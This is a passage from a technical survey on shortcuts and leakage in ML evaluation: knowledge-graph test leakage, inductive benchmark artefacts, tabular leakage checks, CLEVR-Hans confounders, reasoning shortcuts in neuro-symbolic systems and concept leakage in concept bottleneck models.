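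*Realistic Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* (Akrami, Saeef and colleagues, 2020) found that 41,529 of the 59,071 test facts in FB15k (70%) had a reversed copy in the training set, as did 4,658 of the 5,000 in WN18 (93%).

Toutanova and Chen had pointed out the problem in 2015, but researchers kept using the datasets. To show how serious it was, Dettmers, Minervini and colleagues (2017), in *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, wrote a program that does nothing but reverse facts:

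1. For each pair of link types, count how often a training fact of one type has a reversed copy of the other type.
2. Treat the two types as opposites if this share is at least 0.99 minus the share of all facts that lie outside the training set. In FB15k, 18.4% of the facts lie outside it, so the threshold is about 81%.
3. For each test fact, look for a reversed copy outside the test set. If there is one, put its answer at the top of the ranking. Otherwise, give the correct answer a random rank.

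The table shows how often the correct answer came first, a measure called Hits@1. WN18RR and FB15k-237 are corrected versions of the two datasets. ConvE is the neural network Dettmers and colleagues introduced in the same paper, and ComplEx is an older model.

| Model | WN18 | WN18RR | FB15k | FB15k-237 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing program | 95.3% | 35% | 65.8% | 0.7% |
| ConvE | 93.5% | 40% | 55.8% | 23.7% |
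| ComplEx | 93.6% | 41% | 59.9% | 15.8% |
| R-GCN | 69.7% | not reported | 60.1% | 15.3% |

The reversing program beat all three trained models on the original datasets. On FB15k, it did worse when the correct answer only had to be among the top ten, because it cannot produce an answer when it finds no reversed copy.

These rules are true, unlike the rule about 0.0. If Ivory directed the film, the film is one of Ivory's works. A rule extracted from a network trained on FB15k could therefore be faithful to the network, true of the world, and even provably sound. It would still be useless for completing a graph, because Freebase added both facts at the same time, so nobody needs to predict one from the other.

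The leak also affected which models looked best. Akrami and colleagues compared ComplEx with TransE, an earlier, simpler model. On FB15k, ComplEx put the correct answer in its top ten 83.2% of the time, against 62.4% for TransE. On the corrected version, TransE was ahead, with 47.5% against 42.3%.

Programs that mine rules directly from a graph lost just as much. The mean reciprocal rank of one of them, AMIE, fell from 0.797 to 0.308. This measure is an average in which a correct answer counts as 1 if it is ranked first, 1/2 if it is ranked second, and so on.

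### Problems in the corrected versions

FB15k-237 and WN18RR keep only one link type from each inverse pair. They remain standard tests, according to *KG20C & KG20C-QA* (2025), but both still have flaws.

WN18RR kept links that run both ways, such as "similar to", so the reversing program still scored 35% on it. *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* (2020) notes that the WN18RR test set also includes 212 entities that never appear in training, so no model can reasonably predict the roughly 6.7% of test facts that involve them.

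FB15k-237 still contains what Akrami and colleagues call Cartesian product relations, which link every item in one group to every item in another. One links travel destinations to the months for which they have climate data. Since every destination has a climate in January, a model can score well on this relation without learning anything about the destinations. In the original FB15k, 142 of the 1,345 relations were of this kind.

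The filtering may even have created a new clue. According to *Graph Collaborative Attention Network for Link Prediction in Knowledge Graphs* (2025), the makers of FB15k-237 removed test facts about any two entities already linked in the training set. A model could in principle learn to rule out all such pairs, although linked entities in real graphs are often related in several ways.

Later benchmarks introduced another shortcut. They test whether a model can handle entities it has never seen, so they need separate graphs for training and testing. The usual method picks random starting entities, collects their neighbours up to two links away, and uses the facts connecting these entities for training. It then deletes those facts and repeats the process on the rest to build the test graph.

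Shomer, Revolinsky and Tang (2024), in *Towards Better Benchmark Datasets for Inductive Knowledge Graph Completion*, found that Personalised PageRank, which needs no training, could do well on these benchmarks. It follows random links from a starting entity, with a fixed chance of jumping back to the start at each step. It then ranks entities by how often it reaches them, which favours those nearby. It ignores the type of link, so it gives the same answers to "who is Ann's mother?" and "where does Ann work?".

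On FB15k-237, this method put the correct answer in its top ten only 2.7% of the time. On four benchmarks made by deleting facts from FB15k-237, it averaged 42.7%. The deletions explain the difference. True pairs usually had several short paths between them, so they stayed close after some facts were deleted. Unrelated entities had fewer connections and ended up much further apart, which made distance a good predictor of the answer.

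Shomer and colleagues instead divided the original graph into clusters with few links between them and used different clusters for training and testing. On the new versions of WN18RR, the average score of personalised PageRank, which ignores link types, fell from 66% to 45.1%. The score of Neural-LP, the model built to produce rules, fell from 67.6% to 26.4%. Neural-LP's earlier score is little evidence of how well it had learned rules, since personalised PageRank had scored almost as high.

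The repair is incomplete, because personalised PageRank still scored 66.2% on one of the two new WN18RR test graphs, against 75.5% for the best trained model. Three of the five trained models improved slightly on new versions of FB15k-237 with new link types too, so the shortcut had not inflated every score.

### Checks that run automatically

Some recent projects build leakage checks into their software. *KGATE* (2026), a program for training link-prediction models, looks for duplicate, reversed and Cartesian product relations and removes the training facts that reveal test answers.

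*PaMIR* (Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues, 2026) collects 19 public datasets for predicting which borrowers will default. Its software downloads a fixed version of each file and stops with an error if the file's digest, a code computed from its contents, doesn't match a stored value. This guarantees that everyone uses the same data, but not that the data are clean. For example, Edge-IIoTset would pass such a check even though it spells zero in two ways.

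PaMIR therefore also has eight tests for leaks, most of which run again whenever someone changes the code. They check for problems including columns that predict the outcome too well, row numbers that follow the label, and missing values that reveal the label. One test flags a category if it has at least 30 rows, at least 90% of those rows are defaults, and it contains at least half of all defaults. At these thresholds, the test would have caught the value 0.0 in Edge-IIoTset, provided the software read the column as text.

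A test that never reports a leak may be broken, so Liashkov and colleagues confirm that each test catches a recreated version of the leak it targets and ignores a harmless case. When the code changes, the tests on real data run automatically for only seven of the 19 datasets. The other 12 come from a site that the automatic run does not use, so contributors have to test those on their own computers.

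The audit rejected seven other datasets, three of them for legal reasons. One of the other four, HMEQ, appears in other credit benchmarks and has a flaw similar to the one in Edge-IIoTset. Another benchmark's curators found that number formatting and missing values alone separated HMEQ's two classes with an AUC of 0.953.

### Leaks spread over several columns

An early version of PaMIR removed any column that predicted default with an AUC above 0.95 on its own. This rule failed on loans from Bondora, a European lending platform, whose data include 31 columns of information available only after the lender's decision, such as what happened to the loan. Only one of these columns exceeded the threshold, so the rule kept the other 30, which together predicted default perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000. The 46 legitimate columns reached 0.768.

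In the extreme case, an XOR pattern, two columns each contain 0 or 1 equally often, and a row is an attack exactly when they differ. Each column alone has a separation rate of 0 and an accuracy of 50%, but together they determine every label. Testing all pairs of columns would catch this leak, but not one that involves three or more columns.

A test can also miss a leak in a single column if it checks for the wrong pattern. In a set of loans backed by the US Small Business Administration, loan length had an AUC of 0.881, below the threshold. But borrowers defaulted on only 3.6% of the loans whose length was a multiple of 12 months, compared with 87.7% of the others. Loans that ran their full term lasted a whole number of years, so the column partly records how the loan ended.

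PaMIR now checks whether the lender could have known each column's value when the application arrived. This check removes leaking columns no matter how weak each one is, but it requires people who understand what the columns mean. It would not have helped with Edge-IIoTset, because a detector can check whether an arriving packet has an MQTT topic.

Another approach is to give a model only information that should not be enough and see how well it does. *Payroll Fraud Detection in Synthetic HR/ERP Graphs* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did this with a program that generates fictional companies and adds fraud to their records. In a typical case, a new employee's pay goes to an account held by a colleague's emergency contact. On the first version of the data, one graph neural network had an average precision of 0.997, where 1 means it ranked every fraud above everything else. Rules like those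 an auditor would use scored 0.502.

The team then hid everything except who had which type of link to whom. Simple models that only counted each person's links could still tell the frauds from innocent look-alikes, with an AUC of 0.990, because the program had built the two groups differently. For example, people in 48 of the 156 look-alikes listed each other as emergency contacts, which never happened in the 144 frauds. This clue identifies less than a third of the look-alikes, but several such clues together separated the groups almost perfectly.

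In the second version, the program uses the same code to create each fraud and an innocent twin, so both have the same links. Only the records differ, such as whether someone declared a conflict of interest. Models given only the links now had an AUC of 0.493 to 0.514 on the twins, which is about chance. One type of graph network had an average precision of 0.973 on the first version and 0.663 on the second, though the two sets of companies also differed in other ways.

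Chen and colleagues point out that their audit tests only for clues in the links, so it could miss shortcuts that rely on clues in the invented records themselves. Matched twins are also much easier to produce with a program that invents the data than from records of real fraud.

A column that seems to give the answer away does not always affect the results. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) examined a test of software that recommends AI models to users. The data included each item's total likes, which appeared to include the likes that the software had to predict. But adding this total to a recommender did not improve its recommendations, and subtracting the likes to be predicted from the total made no measurable difference.

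## Image classifiers with a wrong rule or a wrong concept

A traffic classifier takes columns that already have names as input, even if some of the names are misleading. An image is a grid of pixels, so a rule such as "stop at a red light" can't apply to it until something has detected the red light. In a neuro-symbolic system, a neural network takes the image and outputs concepts, such as "red light: yes", and a second layer derives an answer from them. If that layer consists of written rules, no rule extraction is needed.

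These systems can still fail in two ways. The network may recognise the concepts correctly while the reasoning layer learns a rule that holds only in the training images. Alternatively, the concepts may not match their names, even though the rules are correct. Ordinary test scores can be excellent in both cases, but the two failures need different repairs.

### The gray cube

*Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2021) introduces CLEVR-Hans, a dataset for studying wrong rules. Its scenes come from CLEVR, a generator of simple 3D images of cubes, spheres and cylinders in various sizes, colours and materials. "Hans" refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. The smaller version, CLEVR-Hans3, has three classes.

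| Class | True rule | Pattern found only in training and validation images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A large cube and a large cylinder | The large cube is gray |
| 2 | A small sphere and a small metal cube | The small sphere is metal |
| 3 | A large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere | None |

In the test images, the large cube can have any colour and the small sphere can be metal or rubber. Each class has 3,000 training, 750 validation and 750 test images. A larger version, CLEVR-Hans7, has seven classes, four of which have such a misleading pattern (a confounder).

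In many earlier confounded datasets, the confounder occupied a separate part of the image, such as a coloured spot in the corner, so a heat map of the pixels the network relied on would reveal it. But the gray colour covers the same pixels as the cube, so the heat map looks right whether the network uses the cube's shape or its colour. Stammer and colleagues illustrate this with coloured handwritten digits. A network trained on images in which each digit had its own colour scored 100% on the training images and 23% when the colours changed. It misclassified one zero as a nine because the zero had the colour of the training nines, even though the heat map correctly highlighted the zero.

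Their neuro-symbolic system first splits a scene into objects and lists each object's attributes, which it learned to do beforehand from ordinary CLEVR scenes. A small transformer then predicts the class from this list, so the rule isn't written down. To find out what the transformer relies on, they used integrated gradients, a method that raises the inputs gradually from zero to their actual values and adds up how strongly the answer responds to each one. This gives a table with separate scores for "gray" and "cube".

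The table below gives accuracy in percent. The validation images contain the confounders and the test images don't.

| Model | CLEVR-Hans3, validation | CLEVR-Hans3, test | CLEVR-Hans7, validation | CLEVR-Hans7, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image network | 99.55 | 70.34 | 96.09 | 84.50 |
| Ordinary network, heat maps corrected | 99.69 | 70.77 | 96.08 | 89.26 |
| Neuro-symbolic system | 98.55 | 81.71 | 96.88 | 90.97 |
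| Neuro-symbolic system, given the true rules | 100.00 | 91.31 | 98.76 | 94.96 |

Using named concepts helped, but the neuro-symbolic system still lost about 17 points on CLEVR-Hans3 once the misleading patterns disappeared. The traffic classifiers whose shortcuts decision trees exposed also did worse when their misleading patterns disappeared. Training the ordinary network to look at the right objects barely helped on CLEVR-Hans3, because the cube was already the right object.

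### One correction for every image

Once the scores show that gray affects the answer, a person can correct this for the whole dataset by specifying that gray should never affect it. Stammer and colleagues simulated such a user by training the reasoning layer with an objective that penalizes any importance integrated gradients assigns to gray.

After the correction, test accuracy on class 1 rose from 52.98% to 83.50%, but accuracy across all three classes rose only from 81.71% to 83.26%. Since the overall figure is an average over the classes, average accuracy on the other two must have fallen, from about 96% to 83%. Perhaps the system relied more heavily on the metal sphere of class 2 once it could no longer use gray. Scores also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 8.44 points for class 1 after the correction. The correction repaired the fault it was aimed at, but anyone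 using this method should check the other classes afterwards.

Reaching the 91.31% in the table took much more help from the simulated user, who supplied the true rule for every class. Someone who knows all the rules could write them into the system and skip the learning. The correction "ignore gray" is more realistic, because a person can see that colour is irrelevant without knowing the full rule. Both corrections change the system itself, not just a surrogate.

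When Stammer and colleagues gave the reasoning layer the correct attributes and the true rules, it was almost always right on the test images. The remaining errors therefore came mostly from recognising the objects.

Researchers still use CLEVR-Hans. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) measures resistance to shortcuts by the gap between validation and test accuracy. In *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* (2025), a neuro-symbolic learner again scored lower on test images than on validation images. According to *Abductive Logical Rule Induction* (2025), a system called NEUMANN avoids the confounders but relies on carefully designed background knowledge.

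### Correct answers from misread digits

In CLEVR-Hans, the system had learned its concepts from labelled examples. Such labels are expensive to collect, so most neuro-symbolic systems don't have them. Developers instead supply the rules and the correct final answers, and expect the network to learn the concepts from these. A reasoning shortcut occurs when the system gives correct answers that follow the rules but has learned the wrong meanings for the concepts.

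*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a survey by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), gives an example with handwritten digits. The system has the correct rule, that the answer is the sum of two digits, and two training examples: images of 4 and 5 with the answer 9, and images of 3 and 2 with the answer 5. It can learn the digits correctly, but it can also misread every digit and still get both answers right. If it reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, it computes 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5.

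Two more examples solve the problem here. If two images of 5 have the answer 10, the system must read 5 as 5, which also determines how it reads 4. If images of 5 and 3 have the answer 8, that determines how it reads 3 and then 2. But some tasks remain ambiguous even when the training data contain every possible combination.

### Counting the shortcuts

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, give a formula for the number of ways a system can misread the concepts and still get every label right. Let g be a combination of true concepts, such as the digits (0, 1), and let β(g) be the label that the rules assign to it. A mapping α turns the true concepts into the ones the network reports. If A is the set of mappings that the network can learn, then:

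number of shortcuts = (number of α in A with β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data) − 1.

The last term subtracts the correct mapping, which always passes. The formula assumes that each image determines its concepts and each combination of concepts determines one label. It counts only definite mappings, so it leaves out systems that divide probability between two readings.

Suppose each image shows two digits, each 0 or 1, and the same recogniser reads them one at a time. It can read 0 and 1 in only four ways. The label is either the XOR of the digits, which is 1 when they differ, or their AND, which is 1 when both are 1. The training data contain all four pairs of digits.

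| What the recogniser does | XOR labels | AND labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reads both digits correctly | All right | All right |
| Swaps 0 and 1 | All right | Wrong for 00 and 11 |
| Always reports 0 | Wrong for 01 and 10 | Wrong for 11 |
| Always reports 1 | Wrong for 01 and 10 | Wrong for 00, 01 and 10 |

Under XOR, the correct mapping and the one that swaps 0 and 1 both keep every label, so there is one shortcut. The swap turns 01 into 10 and 00 into 11, which doesn't change whether the digits differ. Under AND, only the correct mapping keeps every label.

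AND is safe only under these conditions. If the training data contain just 01 and 10, the label is always 0, and the recogniser can swap the digits or always report 0 and still get every label right. How the network reads the image matters even more, because a network that reads both digits together can map each pair to any pair, which allows 4⁴ = 256 mappings. A mapping passes if it sends each pair to a pair with the same label. If M pairs share a label, there are Mᴹ ways to map them. XOR has two pairs for each label, so 2² × 2² = 16 mappings pass, including the correct one. AND has three pairs with label 0 and one with label 1, so 3³ × 1¹ = 27 pass, which gives it more shortcuts than XOR.

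Marconato and colleagues tested how often three systems learned these shortcuts on XOR with three digits and on sums of two digits. They trained the systems on every possible combination and, for each task and system, kept 30 trained copies that fitted the labels almost perfectly. All the XOR copies had learned a shortcut, as had 83% to 100% of the copies for sums. When the systems had to process each digit separately, none learned a shortcut.

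The formula explains this result if the same recogniser reads every digit. With three digits, swapping 0 and 1 changes all three and reverses the XOR label, so the shortcut from the two-digit case no longer works. For sums, pairs of identical digits show which digit is which. For example, only 7 gives 14 when added to itself.

### Checking the rules before training

The count depends on the rules, the training combinations and the type of network, so developers can estimate it before training. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) includes a program, countrss, that translates the conditions into a logical formula and uses a solver to count the solutions. With complete training data for three digits, it finds 6 mappings for AND and 24 for XOR. These totals seem to include the correct mapping. Unlike the shared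 recogniser above, the network may also mix up the digits' positions, and three digits have exactly 6 possible orders, including the correct one. With only one training example, XOR has 192 mappings, and AND has 48 or 336 depending on that example's label.

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, check whether the rules allow exactly one mapping. In their example, a network has to tell apart four symbols that stand for 0, 1, 2 and 3. The rules require the first and last symbols to add up to 3, and the middle two as well. Eight one-to-one mappings satisfy both rules. Fixing the second symbol as 1 leaves two of them, not the four that the paper reports, because the third symbol must then be 2 and only the first and last can still swap values.

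Takemura and colleagues prove that testing whether any two concepts can be swapped is not enough to rule out shortcuts. Suppose that three symbols stand for 0, 1 and 2, and that each must be one more than the symbol before it, with 0 following 2. The sequences 0-1-2, 1-2-0 and 2-0-1 all satisfy the rule, but swapping two values in any of them breaks it. Deciding whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts is co-NP-complete, like Wurm's problem of checking rules extracted from a network.

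Much of their analysis covers only one-to-one mappings, which can miss shortcuts that merge concepts. The benchmark MNIST-Half uses the digits 0 to 4 and the sums 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. A recogniser that reads 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3 gets all of these sums right, as does one that reads them as 4, 1 and 2. Both give two digits the same value, so a search for one-to-one mappings would find no shortcut. Takemura and colleagues' program can also search for mappings that merge concepts, and a developer should use that option.

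Adding 0 + 2 = 2 to MNIST-Half removes both shortcuts, because it fixes the value of 2. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) adds this sum first, then others, to test whether extra rules improve digit recognition. In theory, the later sums are unnecessary, though they may still make training easier.

### Pedestrians read as red lights

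The best-known example of a reasoning shortcut involves a self-driving car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. If its network classifies both as red lights, the car still makes every decision correctly, even on a training set that covers every possible situation. The error is visible only in the explanation, which lists a red light as the reason when the car stops for a pedestrian.

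Developers might reuse the network in an ambulance, which may drive through red lights in an emergency. The new rule is also correct, but the network still classifies pedestrians as red lights, so the ambulance may drive at them. Marconato and colleagues use this example to show why correct decisions on the original task do not make the concepts safe to reuse.

Formal proofs don't correct a wrong concept. A developer might prove that, for every possible input, a self-driving car stops when the concept "pedestrian" is active. But if the concept stays inactive when a real person is in the road, the car might not stop, even though the proof is valid.

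The ambulance example is hypothetical, but the same team also tested DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA, a dataset of real dashcam images labeled with four actions, such as stopping or turning left, and 21 concepts. DeepProbLog gives each concept a probability and combines these probabilities using the rules. When trained only on action labels, it had an F1 score of 71.4% for actions and 39.4% for concepts. Adding concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5% but lowered the action score to 68.2%.

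Shortcuts explain only part of the low concept score. Even a network trained only to recognise the concepts reached just 60.3%, which means many of the concepts are hard to see or badly labelled. The gap of about 21 points between training with and without concept labels is a better indication of how far the system fails to learn the concepts when it is trained only on the actions.

### What rsbench measured

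Bortolotti and colleagues' benchmark suite, rsbench, collects tasks that allow reasoning shortcuts. In one, the system adds two digits, but the digits in each training pair are either both even or both odd. The system can confuse even digits with odd ones and still get the sums right. Another task, SDD-OIA, replaces the dashcam images with computer-generated traffic scenes, so researchers can control what each scene contains and test the ambulance rules.

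The table gives F1 scores (1 is perfect) averaged over ten runs. Logic Tensor Networks are similar to DeepProbLog but use degrees of truth instead of probabilities. The concept bottleneck model learns its final rule from data, and it was given concept labels for a few examples. CLIP is a model pre-trained on images and captions.

| Model | Sums | Digits | Driving actions | Driving concepts | Actions under ambulance rules |
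|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Network using CLIP | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

DeepProbLog's result on sums is the clearest case. It scored 0.94 on the sums but 0.06 on the digits, where random guessing among ten digits would score about 0.1, so the network had learned useful differences between the digits but given them the wrong values.

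The driving results are harder to interpret. Both systems with built-in rules did worse under the ambulance rules, as expected, but the scores don't show whether confusing pedestrians with red lights was the cause. The last two models have no separate rule layer to replace, so it is unclear what the ambulance test measures for them. Their concept scores are also less reliable, because Bortolotti and colleagues had to estimate the concepts from the networks' internal values, and this can add noise. Across the five models, a higher concept score did not go with a better ambulance score. The concept bottleneck model ranked first on concepts and last on the ambulance test, and the CLIP network's rankings were the reverse.

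### Labels, extra tasks and reconstruction

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts. If people label every concept in every possible combination, only the correct mapping remains, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of concepts. With fewer labels, a flexible network can learn the labelled cases and still get the others wrong.

Marconato and colleagues tested partial labels and two other remedies on the even-and-odd task. One was reconstruction, in which a second network redraws the image from the concepts. The other was an entropy term, which rewards the system for using all the concept values equally often. Semantic Loss, the second system in the table, is trained with a penalty for breaking the rules. The figures are F1 scores for the digits, in percent.

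| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy term | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Some concept labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Concept labels and entropy term | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

No single remedy worked well, although all these systems already read each digit separately. Combining concept labels with the entropy term worked for two of the three systems. Reconstruction requires training a second network to redraw each digit from the value the system gives it. This prevents the system from giving 3 and 5 the same value, because the second network couldn't redraw both digits from one value. It can't prevent the system from swapping digits' values, since the second network can learn to draw a 4 whenever it receives the value 3. Redrawing a whole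 street scene is also much harder than redrawing a digit. Even on the digit task, reconstruction alone lowered Logic Tensor Networks' score for the sums from 98.1% to 76.3%.

Developers can also train the system on several tasks that share the same concepts. In a separate experiment with three pairs of digits, all three systems had digit scores of about 0% when they learned only sums, and 38% to 78% when they learned only products. Learning both raised the scores to between 98.3% and 99.8%. This requires a second set of labels, and developers have to find a second task that removes the ambiguity.

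The 2026 survey by Marconato and colleagues claims that with two training examples, one containing the digits 4 and 5 and the other 3 and 2, learning both the sum and the product leaves only the correct reading of the digits. But a system that swaps 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 still gets both sums and both products right. A third example with 5 and 3 would rule out this swap, because the system would read them as 4 and 2, which add up to 6 instead of 8.

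Developers can sometimes add a rule instead. For the car, the survey suggests adding the rule that red and green lights can't be on together. If a pedestrian appears next to a green light, the network then can't report a red light without breaking the rule or changing how it classifies the green one. This works only if the data contain such scenes. For sums, any extra rule would change what addition means.

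The survey also lists which remedies have prevented all shortcuts on which benchmarks. Concept labels did so on digits and on two sets of simple shapes. On BDD-OIA, which contains real driving images, none of the four remedies with a reported result, including concept labels, prevented all shortcuts.

### Making the system admit doubt

If the shortcuts can't be removed, a system can still show which concepts are unreliable. The bears method trains several recognisers, usually five to ten, and encourages them to solve the task with different concepts. One may classify pedestrians as red lights while another does the reverse, but all of them have to recognise green lights correctly. Averaging their outputs gives high confidence for green lights and low confidence for the other two. In tests, this made the confidence scores more informative, but it requires training several networks and doesn't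 correct any concept.

A single recogniser often can't represent this kind of uncertainty, because it gives each concept a separate probability. In the XOR example, a system that can't distinguish 10 from 01 should give each pair a probability of 50%. With separate probabilities, the closest it can get is 50% for each digit being 1. It then also gives 00 and 11 a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% each, although both have the wrong label. Averaging several recognisers avoids this because each one can give a different pair a probability of 100%. A newer method, NeSyDM, fills in the concepts step by step, so later choices can depend on earlier ones. It needs only one model, and the survey reports that its confidence scores are at least as reliable as those of bears.

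These scores can also reduce the amount of labelling needed, because people can label the most uncertain concepts first. But recognisers can agree and still be wrong if they have all learned the same shortcut.

### Prompting a pre-trained model instead

A different approach avoids training the recogniser on the task. In *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) asked large pre-trained models to name the concepts and passed their answers to an ordinary program. Because these models aren't trained on the program's final answers, they can't learn a shortcut from them.

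They compared this approach with two trained neuro-symbolic systems, Scallop and ISED, on five tasks. The table shows by how much the best trained system outperformed the best prompted model.

| Task | Lead of the trained system |
|---|---|
| Adding five handwritten digits | 11 points |
| Evaluating handwritten arithmetic | 25 points |
| Working out family relations from a text | −39 points |
| Naming a plant from a leaf | 31 points |
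| Answering questions about CLEVR scenes | −15 points |

Larger prompted models did better. The prompted models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which much stronger models have since replaced, so the trained systems' remaining leads may now be smaller or gone. The trained systems were also more sensitive to small changes in the images. Adding 3% random noise lowered their accuracy on handwritten arithmetic by 21 points, compared with 6 points for the prompted models.

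Stein and colleagues then looked at cases where the trained system was right and the prompted model was wrong. The trained system identified the true concepts in none of these cases for family relations, 14% for CLEVR and 16% for leaves. For one text, it made up the fact that Benjamin is Timothy's son and used it to reach the right answer. These percentages don't show how often trained systems misread concepts in general, because they cover only cases that the prompted model got wrong.

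The leaf program identifies a plant using a decision tree based on the leaf's edge, shape and texture. In the selected cases, human volunteers rejected the trained system's description of the edge 58.8% of the time and of the shape 60% of the time, even though the descriptions led to the right plant. The volunteers also often disagreed with one another, and their agreement on texture was barely above chance, so some of these features may not be visible in the photographs.

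Stein and colleagues call this behaviour symbol hallucination, a broader term than reasoning shortcut because it also covers faulty programs. For example, a folded leaf may look oblong in a picture although its species has elliptical leaves. A prompted model that correctly reports that the leaf looks oblong then identifies the wrong plant, while a system trained on the answers learns to call the leaf elliptical. A low score for the prompted model can therefore mean that the program needs correcting.

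Pre-trained models have also failed to identify basic visual concepts in studies cited in Marconato and colleagues' 2026 survey. The survey describes it as an open question whether these models have reasoning shortcuts too. According to the survey, systems that learn their rules and concepts together can have far more shortcuts than systems with fixed rules.

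## Bird and digit classifiers whose concepts carry hidden information

Reasoning shortcuts arise mostly when nobody labels the concepts. Some systems are trained with a label for every concept in every image, but their concepts can still carry hidden information. For example, a network may correctly predict that a bird has a yellow forehead, while the exact number it outputs for that concept also encodes other facts about the bird.

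*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) gave the usual design its name. One network, g, turns an image x into a score for each named concept, usually between 0 and 1. A second network, f, predicts the label from these scores alone, so the prediction is f(g(x)). If g misses a bone spur in a knee X-ray, a doctor can correct that concept's score, and f then makes a new prediction. In the paper's tests, these models made about as many errors as ordinary networks.

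Much of the research uses CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Each photograph comes with 312 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, of which researchers usually keep about 110. Because the original labels are noisy, researchers take a majority vote within each species. If most raven photographs have the label "black wings", every raven photograph gets it. The labels therefore describe the species rather than the individual photograph, so a bird can be labelled as having a white belly even if a branch hides its belly.

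There are three ways to train the two networks:

- **Independent.** The first network learns the concept labels. The second learns to predict the species from the true concept values and never sees the first network's scores during training.
- **Sequential.** The first network learns the concept labels, and the second then learns from its scores.
- **Joint.** Both learn at once, by minimising the label error plus λ times the concept error. A small λ makes correct concepts less important.

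### Reading a rule from the concepts

Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*, designed the second network so that people can read rules from it:

1. For each class, add up the sizes of the weights that lead out of each concept, ignoring their signs.
2. Turn these totals into shares that add up to 1. Divide each share by the largest one, and multiply the concept's score by the result.
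3. During training, penalise the entropy of the shares, which is lowest when a single concept has all the weight. Most concepts then fade out.
4. After training, keep only the concepts whose rescaled share is at least 0.5. Treat a score of 0.5 or more as "true" and anything lower as "false".
5. List the combinations of true and false concepts for which the network predicts the class. Starting with the most common, join them with "or" for as long as this improves accuracy on validation data.

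One of the rules for CUB is:

yellow-headed blackbird ↔ yellow forehead ∧ black primary colour

The arrow means "exactly when" and ∧ means "and". The CUB rules had fewer than four terms on average and an F1 score of 95.2% against the true species. Barbiero and colleagues also report a fidelity of 99.86%, which may be less impressive than it looks. If the paper scores each of the 200 species separately, a rule that never applies would agree with the network on about 99.5% of images.

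*Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Deep Concept Reasoner, which builds a new rule for each image. The reasoner gives every concept a truth value between 0 and 1 and an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Two small networks use the embeddings to determine which concepts matter for a class and whether each should be true or false. The system then applies the rule to the truth values alone. For a banana, the rule might be "yellow and not round". If "yellow" is 0.8 and "round" is 0.1, then "not round" is 0.9, and the rule takes the smaller value, 0.8.

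The Deep Concept Reasoner added two handwritten digits correctly 97.4% of the time without digit labels or the rules of addition. The best system with the rules built in reached 98.0%. One rule the Deep Concept Reasoner learned was that the sum is 17 exactly when the digits are 9 and 8, in either order.

### What a true-or-false rule leaves out

Suppose species A and B both have a yellow forehead, and this is the only concept. The first network gives A a score of 0.9 and B a score of 0.6. The second network calculates 10 × (score − 0.75) and outputs "A" if the result is positive and "B" if it is negative.

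| Bird | Yellow forehead? | Score | Result | Network's answer | Answer after a user sets the score to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species A | True | 0.9 | 1.5 | A | A |
| Species B | True | 0.6 | −1.5 | B | A |

The network predicts every concept and species correctly. But both scores count as "true", so a rule over true and false values must give both species the same answer. The rule's fidelity is 50% if the species are equally common. If a user corrects the concept score by confirming that species B has a yellow forehead, the network's species prediction changes from right to wrong.

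Concept leakage occurs when a concept's numerical value carries information about the label beyond the concept itself. Unlike dataset leakage, it can happen with clean data. Barbiero and colleagues point out that the scores (0.1, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.9) both become (false, true) when converted to Boolean values, and suggest splitting such concepts into finer ones. That works if the difference has a meaning, such as pale yellow and bright yellow, but if 0.9 is only a code for "species A", no concept name would describe it accurately.

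The Deep Concept Reasoner avoids using the scores as a code, but extra information in the embeddings can still affect which rule it writes. For two birds with identical truth values, it could write "A if the forehead is yellow" for one and "A if the forehead is not yellow" for the other. It would apply both rules correctly, but the reader wouldn't know why they differ. The method joins rules with "or" to describe a whole class, and joining these two would give a condition that is always true. Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that the combined rules may not match the model's exact reasoning. They also found that the method outperformed other readable models by the most where the embeddings held more information than the truth values.

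### Concepts that should have been useless

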